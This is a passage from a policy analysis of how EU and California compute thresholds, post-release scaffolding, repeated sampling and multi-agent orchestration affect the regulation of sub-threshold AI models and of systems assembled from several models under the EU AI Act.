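- at 10 times, one year
- at 20 times, about nine months

From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, training compute fell by a factor of nearly 3 per year. V3 is also the stronger model, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell faster than that. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that 3 is more like a lower bound than a middle estimate. The rate may also vary with scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests otherwise, so small models may have gained less than these figures imply.

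### Models on either side of the line

Epoch publishes compute estimates and index scores for many models, some of them from 2026:

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
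| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No score |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, April 2026 | No estimate | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | No estimate | 158 |

Kimi K2.5, trained with 58 per cent of the compute set as the EU threshold, scores within two points of GPT-5 and slightly above Grok 4, which may have used more than 80 times as much training compute. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, in January 2026 a model that the EU does not presume to have systemic risk performed about as well as the best models of the previous summer.

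DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the line that its status is uncertain. Epoch's estimate of its training compute is 3 per cent below 10^25, well within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts. If that estimate leaves out synthetic data, the trillion tokens in the example above would push the model over the line. Epoch has no compute estimate for Kimi K2.6 or for GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so outsiders can't tell which side of the line these models are on.

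The American threshold leaves room for much stronger models. GPT-5 had the highest score of its time, and if the speculative figure for its training compute is right, it used only two-thirds of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model in California.

### The distance to the frontier

The most capable models have also improved, and by some measures faster. All the Chinese models in the table are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. Open-weight models overlap a good deal with sub-threshold models, though the two groups are not identical. This is partly because many open-weight developers can't afford the largest training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

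Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The gap on any given day averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

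The true lag is probably longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of training and the others then close the gap by working out what it did.

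The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes open-weight models' lag in dangerous skills as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is at 97 per cent of the EU threshold, was one of the open-weight models that matched older closed systems in AISI's tests.

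A model can be well behind the frontier and still do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. It also lists a test in which the same model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. (GLM-5.3 may or may not be a sub-threshold model, since its training compute is unclear.)

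Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has advanced by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so models just below a fixed threshold would take about three and a half years to make a gain of that size, while the frontier would take less than two. On these numbers, the best models below the threshold keep improving but fall further behind the frontier.

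In a contest such as cyber defence, where the defenders can use stronger models, a sub-threshold model becomes less of a threat as it falls behind. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous even if a better model existed elsewhere.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no formula updates the thresholds automatically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated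 regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

California's yearly review produces only a recommendation, so legislators would have to change the threshold. Of these thresholds, only the Commission's test for general-purpose models has clearly changed, between the draft and final guidelines.

Much of the pressure on the EU threshold is also to raise it. Bertuzzi reports that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and many of them will be ordinary products by then. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Like Hooker's moving threshold, this would keep regulators' workload manageable.

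In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for the opposite direction, reasoning that a ban on training above a set amount of compute would have to lower its limit as methods improve, or dangerous models would eventually fit beneath it. The same logic applies to a threshold that triggers duties, but following it would be drastic. To cover in 2026 the capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the EU would need a threshold of about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about 4.6 × 10^22 if it falls by a factor of 6. The second figure is below the Commission's threshold for calling a model general-purpose. Hundreds of small developers might then have to carry out systemic-risk evaluations, most of them for harmless models.

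A threshold of 10^26 would spare those developers, but it would also exempt much stronger models from the presumption of systemic risk. Of the models in the table with a compute estimate, only Grok 4 would still meet the threshold. A company could then build an agent network from several models as capable as GPT-5, and none of the models' providers would face the heavier duties unless the Commission designated its model.

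## How much scaffolds and orchestration add to a model

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can give it tools, run it many times on the same problem or divide the work among several copies, all after the developer has finished testing. Where the law requires developers to evaluate a model for dangers, they do most of the evaluation around the time of release. Does that evaluation establish an upper limit on what a system built on the model can do later?

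An evaluation shows what a model achieved with a given set of tools, number of attempts and budget, and someone may later find a setup that gets more out of it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore recommended treating the measured level of a dangerous capability as a lower bound. A regulator needs to know how far above that bound a good scaffold can take a model, and on which tasks. A sub-threshold model may not have had such an evaluation.

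### Where the gains come from

Tools let a model hand over work that ordinary software does better. The cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed include Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It hardly improved on translation, even though it had a translator.

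Repeated sampling means running the model many times on one problem and keeping the best result. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The real figure is usually lower because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and if the chance on each attempt is zero, no number of attempts will help.

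The extra attempts are also useless unless something can pick out the successful one. This is often easy for computer code, since a program can run and test each candidate. For school maths problems, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to rate proposed solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model that submitted the best-rated of 100 solutions then beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. An attacker looking for a software flaw can also check each attempt easily, by trying the attack. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would take much longer to find out which of twenty sets of instructions was right.

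Repeated sampling also shows how inference compute can substitute for training compute. In AlphaCode, a family of models for programming contests, a version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs did better than one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, but the smaller one used roughly 30 times as much compute at inference, because it ran a thousand times as often and each run took about a thirtieth of the compute.

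These amounts are tiny compared with the compute used in training. For a model from the four-agent example, with 50 billion parameters and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 10^15 FLOP. A thousand attempts therefore take 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the training compute. A small company or a criminal could afford that for one important problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once might need only 10^24 with enough sampling and reasoning, but it asserts this hundredfold saving without measuring it.

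Dividing the work among agents helps when a task has independent parts. Each agent then deals with less text, and several can work at the same time, although some detail gets lost in the messages between them. Combining models with different training can help because they make different mistakes. One may find an answer that the others miss, though the system still has to recognise it as correct.

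### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on a maths test are hard to compare with improvements on a coding test, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement from an enhancement. For a model trained with compute C, the gain is C′ / C, where C′ is the estimated training compute at which a model of the same family would match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement.

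Suppose a scaffold brings a fivefold gain on some task to the model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The model then does that task as well as a plain model trained with

5 × (3 × 10^24) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The plain model would exceed the EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk, while the model in the scaffold would remain at 30 per cent of it. Fine-tuning the latter to use the scaffold would barely change that figure, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, or under 3 × 10^22 FLOP here.

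Most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey had a gain above 5, and some were far higher:

| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Over 20 | About the same |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Translation | None | About the same |
| Reasoning step by step | Several benchmarks | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
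| Agent that tests and revises its own programs (LATS) | Programming | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best-rated of 100 solutions | School maths problems | Over 26 | About 200 times |

Each gain holds only for the task on which researchers measured it. More training compute makes a model better at almost everything, whereas a calculator helps it only with arithmetic. If the fivefold gain in the example is a gain in arithmetic, the model still writes, plans and translates like one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator therefore can't multiply a model's training compute by a single gain and compare the product with the threshold. For Toolformer, the multiplier would range from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

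The gain can also change with the size of the model. It becomes very large where extra training barely helps, because the plain model would then need an enormous amount of compute to catch up. One estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test for a model that its developers had fine-tuned on scientific papers and that submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible. They ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had a motive to choose tests on which their methods did well. They also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so the gains should not simply multiply. The survey is good evidence that cheap changes after training can be worth a fivefold or greater increase in training compute on particular tasks, but its figures are too rough to write into a law.

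### One model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives a more recent comparison. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, the third of which consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize ran the same model, Astra, in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every developer's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that earlier work remains available. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, but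 those runs used different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to maximum in both, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

The better scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also cost less to run, at about $17,300 on the maximum setting compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness. Across all settings, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both. The gain came from not having to work out the same things again after every move, so a rule that counted inference compute, as some have proposed, would have missed it.

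OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

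Some of the scaffolds' apparent gain may come from the Standard harness handicapping the models, which OpenAI trains to work with their earlier reasoning in view. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, where a common handicap does little harm, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the higher score. OpenAI's staff say Sol's low scores puzzled them at first, so even a developer can underestimate its own model until it examines the test closely.

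The two harnesses also make it easy to misread progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol on that harness, and changing the harness added another 37.

A third scaffold, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. For one maze game, it wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting how patrols would move. So a capable model can build part of its own scaffold during a task, which makes it harder for an evaluator to specify in advance what tools a future system will have.

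Outsiders can also look for better scaffolds. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The claim is weak evidence because the figure is the vendor's own and may come from different games.

### Many attempts and three models

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a better documented case of an outsider's system. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

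Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some runs present the puzzle as text, some present it as a picture, and some have the model write a program that transforms the grid. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there and saves the cost of the rest. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates and their reasoning, then picks two answers, which may combine parts of several candidates. A points system then turns the judges' choices into two final guesses.

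The judges matter because on the hardest puzzles most candidates often give the same wrong answer. On the public puzzles, the system solved seven more of the 167 test grids with the judges than it would have with a majority vote.

ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land had not seen, and it scored 72.9 per cent. On its own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at the setting Land used, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6. The system therefore beat GPT-5.2, its best component with a listed score, by 20 points, but it cost $38.99 per puzzle compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2. Land blames part of the cost on failed requests to OpenAI's servers. The system failed on some puzzles, including one where all 29 candidate answers from its three models were wrong.

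This is weaker evidence for combining models than it looks, because GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging. When Land tried a mixed panel of judges, it did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2. Much of the gain could come from running one strong model many times, in different ways, and choosing well among the results. The headline score doesn't separate that effect from the contribution of the other two models.

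Land developed the approach on earlier models, then assembled the final version in December 2025 and submitted it mid-month. He has also published the code. Working alone with AI assistance, he used models from three companies and quickly reached a verified score that none of those companies had reached with its own products. When ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026, the next-best system on its leaderboard had 54.2 per cent. Newer models then narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and Land expects any fixed system's advantage over its best component to keep shrinking as models improve.

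### More agents at the same cost

A team of agents may do better than a single agent simply because it uses more compute, so measuring what the team adds requires holding the budget constant. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams and single agents with the same tools, the same prompts and matched reasoning budgets. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. They ran each model as a single agent and in four types of team. In one type, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the other three, the agents reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did both.

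| Task | Average success of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The range matters more than the average, and the records of what the agents did help to explain it. In financial analysis, a single agent searched for news, then for company filings, and covered neither well. In a team, one agent studied regulation and news, another studied the filings and a third studied the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the stones. The team gave one agent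 the recipe and had another check supplies that all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

Tomašev and colleagues also use financial analysis to illustrate how agents might divide labour. The experiment partly supports them, because the success rate rose from 35 per cent with a single agent to 63 per cent with a team that had an orchestrator. But since single agents could already do the task some of the time, the teams were more reliable and did not gain a new ability.

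The most robust finding is that teams help less where a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above roughly 45 per cent, adding more agents tended to make results worse. The exact threshold is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per configuration for two of the six tasks, and their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results.

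Larger teams also spend more of their effort on communication. The fitted curve implies that ten agents would take about 157 turns to complete a task, compared with about 7 for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency does not rise steadily with the number of agents, and that a fixed structure for communication reduces some of the overhead.

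The matched budget makes this a fair test of teamwork but a poor guide to the most a group of agents can do, because somebody who badly wants a result, such as an attacker with a valuable target, can give ten agents ten times the budget of one.

### Systems built from smaller models

Most of the large recent gains come from models that were at or near the frontier at the time, which is the main weakness of this evidence for a debate about sub-threshold models. In the older cases in Davidson and colleagues' survey, small models beat much larger ones, but each case involved a single model with a scaffold on a narrow kind of problem. The survey also found that larger models often benefit more. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools at all.

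Kim and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Teams built only from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models in the study, improved up to seven agents and then got worse. The researchers also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. When the agents debated as equals, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. The strength of the agents doing the work mattered more than the strength of the orchestrator, so a company could probably use a cheaper model as the orchestrator but not for the other agents.

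Contests with strict compute limits give another indication of how much scaffolds add. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. Google's small commercial model Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6 per cent on a different but comparable set at $0.23 each. In the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, one entry that ARC Prize singled out used the organisers' template for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Its best run had all of its extra components turned off.

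None of these tests shows a group of sub-threshold models matching the best model of its day over a broad range of tasks. However, the sub-threshold Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, one of the strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested, five months after GPT-5's release. Results from frontier models may therefore apply to sub-threshold models within about a year. Frontier developers can use the same scaffolds, so scaffolding would not necessarily help sub-threshold systems catch up. It could still bring them to a fixed level of danger sooner than tests of the models alone would suggest.

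### What a test at release can establish

Whatever the law requires, a developer can make its evaluation more informative by testing with the best scaffolds available. On ARC-AGI-3, this would have closed most of the gap, because the better settings already existed. It would not have covered a system like Land's, which nobody had designed yet.

Davidson and colleagues suggest starting precautions below the dangerous level of capability, as a safety buffer for improvements that nobody has made yet. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. That low pass mark is easier to understand given repeated sampling, because under the assumptions of the formula above, a user who can recognise success and makes 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

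It is hard to decide how wide the buffer should be. The same enhancement can give a 20-fold gain on one task and none on another, and a buffer wide enough for the worst case would impose heavy precautions on many harmless models. The buffer also shrinks as scaffolds improve, so the developer would have to repeat the test periodically, even if it had not changed the model.

A buffer set for a single model cannot fully account for the other models it may work with. Models that evaluators judge safe individually can still do harm in combination, and a developer cannot know which other models a customer will choose. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring groups of agents directly, by tracking the hardest tasks the most capable groups can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. The company that assembles a system is usually better placed to do this monitoring than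 any of the models' developers, but a rule based on training compute does not require it to.

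## How the EU AI Act classifies a system built from several models

The EU AI Act regulates finished products as well as models, so a company that assembles a system from other developers' models may have its own duties. Those duties depend mainly on the system's purpose, and the Act's systemic-risk tier applies only to models. A company that assembles a very capable system can therefore have few duties if the system's purpose is not on one of the Act's lists.

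### Models and systems

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product safety law, under which a product's risk depends on the purpose its maker intends. General-purpose models have no fixed purpose, so legislators added separate rules for them, now Chapter V, late in the negotiations. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) predicts that the boundary between the two sets of rules will become harder to maintain as products combine more models.

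Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display generality and be able to become part of many different systems. The Act does not define "AI model" itself. Its recitals add only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

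A company can place either a model or a system on the market, but only a system can have a deployer. Chapter V therefore imposes duties on model providers but not on businesses that use the models. A company that provides both a general-purpose model and a system built on it has the duties of a model provider and a system provider.

For systems, the Act uses four classes:

| Class | What puts a system in it | Main duties | Date |
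|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice listed in Article 5, such as harmful manipulation or social scoring | Companies may not sell or use the system for that practice | Already applies, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | A role in a product under Annex I, or a purpose listed in Annex III | Risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, robustness | Annex III: 2 December 2027. Annex I: 2 August 2028 |
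| Transparency | Direct interaction with people, or synthetic content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking or labelling content | 2 August 2026, with four more months to mark the output of older systems |
| Everything else | None of the above | Supporting AI literacy among staff | Already applies |

The classes can overlap, so a high-risk system that interacts with customers is also subject to transparency duties. Annex III covers purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

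*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### The bank's four agents

Suppose the investment bank from the earlier example runs all four agents itself, each on a different model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each model's developer has the documentation duties of the ordinary tier, but none of the models is presumed to have systemic risk. The bank is both provider and deployer because it built the system and uses it.

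If the agents only write reports on listed companies for the bank's own analysts, that purpose is not in Annex III. The bank still has some transparency duties. It must generally mark the text as artificial in a form that software can read. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company's agents that collect market news overnight and publish a newsletter in the morning. If nobody checks the newsletter before it goes out, the company has to label it as AI-generated.

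It is less clear whether Agent B must disclose that it is an AI when it emails a company's press office with a question. Hacker and Holweg think an agent that writes an email need not do so, because the recipient does not interact with the system directly. But the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, as Nugteren describes them, would require disclosure wherever interaction with a person is likely and the provider can't reliably tell whether it will occur.

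Now suppose the bank gives the same agents loan applicants' financial records. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the system becomes high-risk, even if its models, tools and orchestrating program are unchanged. From December 2027 the bank will have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is robust.

An increase in capability does not change the system's class. The bank might install a better orchestrating program and find that the agents can discover and exploit flaws in other companies' software. If it still uses them only for reports on listed companies, the system stays in the same class. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar gap with a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. An error could affect millions of machines, but the agent fits no category in Annex I or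 Annex III.

A few of the Act's rules do depend on what a system can do. Hacker and Holweg read the bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and social scoring as applying to a system capable of these things, even if its provider intended something else. The Act has no comparable rule for a system capable of helping somebody with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It deals with such dangers mainly through the systemic-risk tier, and each of the bank's models is below that tier's threshold.

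National authorities have some power to fill the gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they can evaluate a system that presents a risk and re-examine one that its provider has classed as not high-risk. Such a review could lead to a recall, but an authority first has to notice the system. These powers do not require the bank to test the combination before using it.

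High-risk systems that reach the market before the new duties apply also get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. This is a sensible compromise for a conventional product, but the operator of an agent network may replace a model or rewrite the orchestrating program every few weeks. The recital that explains the grace period does not specify which of those changes would be significant.

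### Systems with no particular purpose

Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. This includes assembled systems meant to do almost anything a customer asks. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a deployer does not change the system's status by restricting it to one task. The status has little practical effect because the Act imposes almost no extra duties on general-purpose systems.

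Hacker and Holweg argue that a general-purpose system is not automatically high-risk just because a customer could use it to rank job applicants or mark exams. A system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. Article 25 also covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk when someone changes their purpose, which would be pointless if every such system were high-risk from the start.

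The Commission took a stricter view in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, a month after Hacker and Holweg's paper. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

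If the Commission keeps this rule, a company that sells a network of agents for any kind of office work will have to accept the high-risk duties or seriously restrict the product. That would close much of the gap for general products, but less of it for specialised ones. For example, a system of several small models that work together to find software flaws has a definite purpose that is not on the high-risk list.

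Providers classify their own systems, and regulators do not have to approve them before sale. This leaves much to the provider's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study, published in 2023, in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

### Could the whole system count as a model?

If a system built from several models could count as a general-purpose model, its provider might have to add up the models' training compute. The bank's four models would then total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

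The Act's wording gives this idea some support. The Act does not define "AI model", and a group of agents could well display significant generality and perform many distinct tasks. Article 3(63) also applies regardless of how a provider places the model on the market, so it would not matter that customers reached all the agents through one interface.

Hacker and Holweg reject the idea. They take the meaning of "model" from computer science because the legislators chose a technical term. Their definition is much the same as that of Sun and colleagues, and leaves out the interface, the tools and the orchestrating program. If a database the system searches counted as part of the model, a business that connected its own files to somebody else's model could become the provider of a general-purpose model, which the legislators did not intend.

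For separate models that exchange text, this is probably the better reading. But a company could train several models and a router together until the parts were useless on their own. Under the test Sun and colleagues propose, the result would be one model, like a mixture of experts, and all its training compute would count. Some systems would fall between these cases, with models that are fine-tuned to work together but can each still do a job alone. The Act contains no test for such a group, and a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to keep the parts separable.

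Hacker and Holweg leave open one other way Chapter V could apply. A company whose scaffold introduces significant new risks might become the provider of a modified model, even if it used less than a third of the original training compute. The main objection, which they also raise, is that such risks arise in the system and Chapter V applies only to models. The Court of Justice of the EU would have to settle the point.

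### Buying agents from suppliers

In the contracted chain, each of the bank's three suppliers is the provider of its own agent. If the bank builds a new system from these agents and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider of that system.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one that is already high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the supplier of Agent C sells it for reading company filings, and the bank uses it to decide on loan applications. The bank, not the supplier, then has the full duties of a provider for that use.

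The bank may find these duties hard to meet. Article 10, for example, sets standards for the data used to train a high-risk system, but the bank never saw that data. Under Article 25(2), as the Omnibus amended it, the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it "clearly specified", for instance in its instructions, that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

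Hacker and Holweg point out another weakness in this duty to cooperate. Legislators removed the developers of general-purpose models from it during the negotiations on the original Act, and the amended rule still refers to the providers of AI systems. The bank can demand help from the supplier of Agent C, but apparently not from the company that trained the model inside it. Article 53 does require model developers to give some information to businesses that build on their models, though much less than a full account of the training data. Hacker and Holweg want to extend the duty to model developers.

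EU law on medical devices classifies software by the purpose its manufacturer gives it. If a hospital uses a general-purpose agent to diagnose patients, the agent may not be a medical device at all, because its maker never intended it as one. Article 6(1) of the AI Act relies on that law, so the agent might not count as high-risk either. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 should prevail as the more specific rule, making the hospital a provider, but they would prefer an amendment that says so.

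These rules apply only when someone gives the system a high-risk purpose. Article 25 then determines which company is responsible. A company that combines ten models for a purpose that is not high-risk does not take on a duty to assess them together.

### Who supervises what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of other products, supervise most AI systems.

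Under an exception in Article 75, the AI Office supervises both a general-purpose model and a system built on it if they come from the same provider. The Omnibus extended this exception to separate providers in the same corporate group, and gave the AI Office the powers of a national authority over such systems. The Commission also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines.

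The exception does not cover systems under Annex I or systems used in the administration of justice, by police and border authorities, or by financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The bank's system would therefore stay with a national authority even if the bank had trained all four models itself.

Under these rules, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that a large developer builds on its own model, but a national authority supervises a system that a start-up assembles from three other companies' models. It is unclear which of them supervises a system in which a company combines its own model with two it has bought. The recital on Article 75 refers to "the system and the model", as though each system had only one model.

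Because supervision is split in this way, the authority responsible for an assembled system does not receive the developers' safety reports on its models, and for sub-threshold models there may be no such reports. Gardhouse and colleagues add that authorities at both levels have trouble hiring specialists. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, not all of whom worked on enforcement. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the Office alone supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then, the operator may have replaced several of the system's models.

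### The dispute over whether the Act covers agents

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too. However, the Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if needed. It has invited bids for work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

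*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defends the same reading of the definitions. It argues that legislators deliberately left out the word "agent" so that the law would not need rewriting whenever engineers changed their designs. An agent meets every part of Article 3(1), and the duties that apply to it depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects. The duties for a recruitment agent and a marketing agent may therefore be very different even if their software is nearly identical. The paper also maps agents to other EU laws, including those on data protection and cybersecurity, which may apply when the AI Act requires little.

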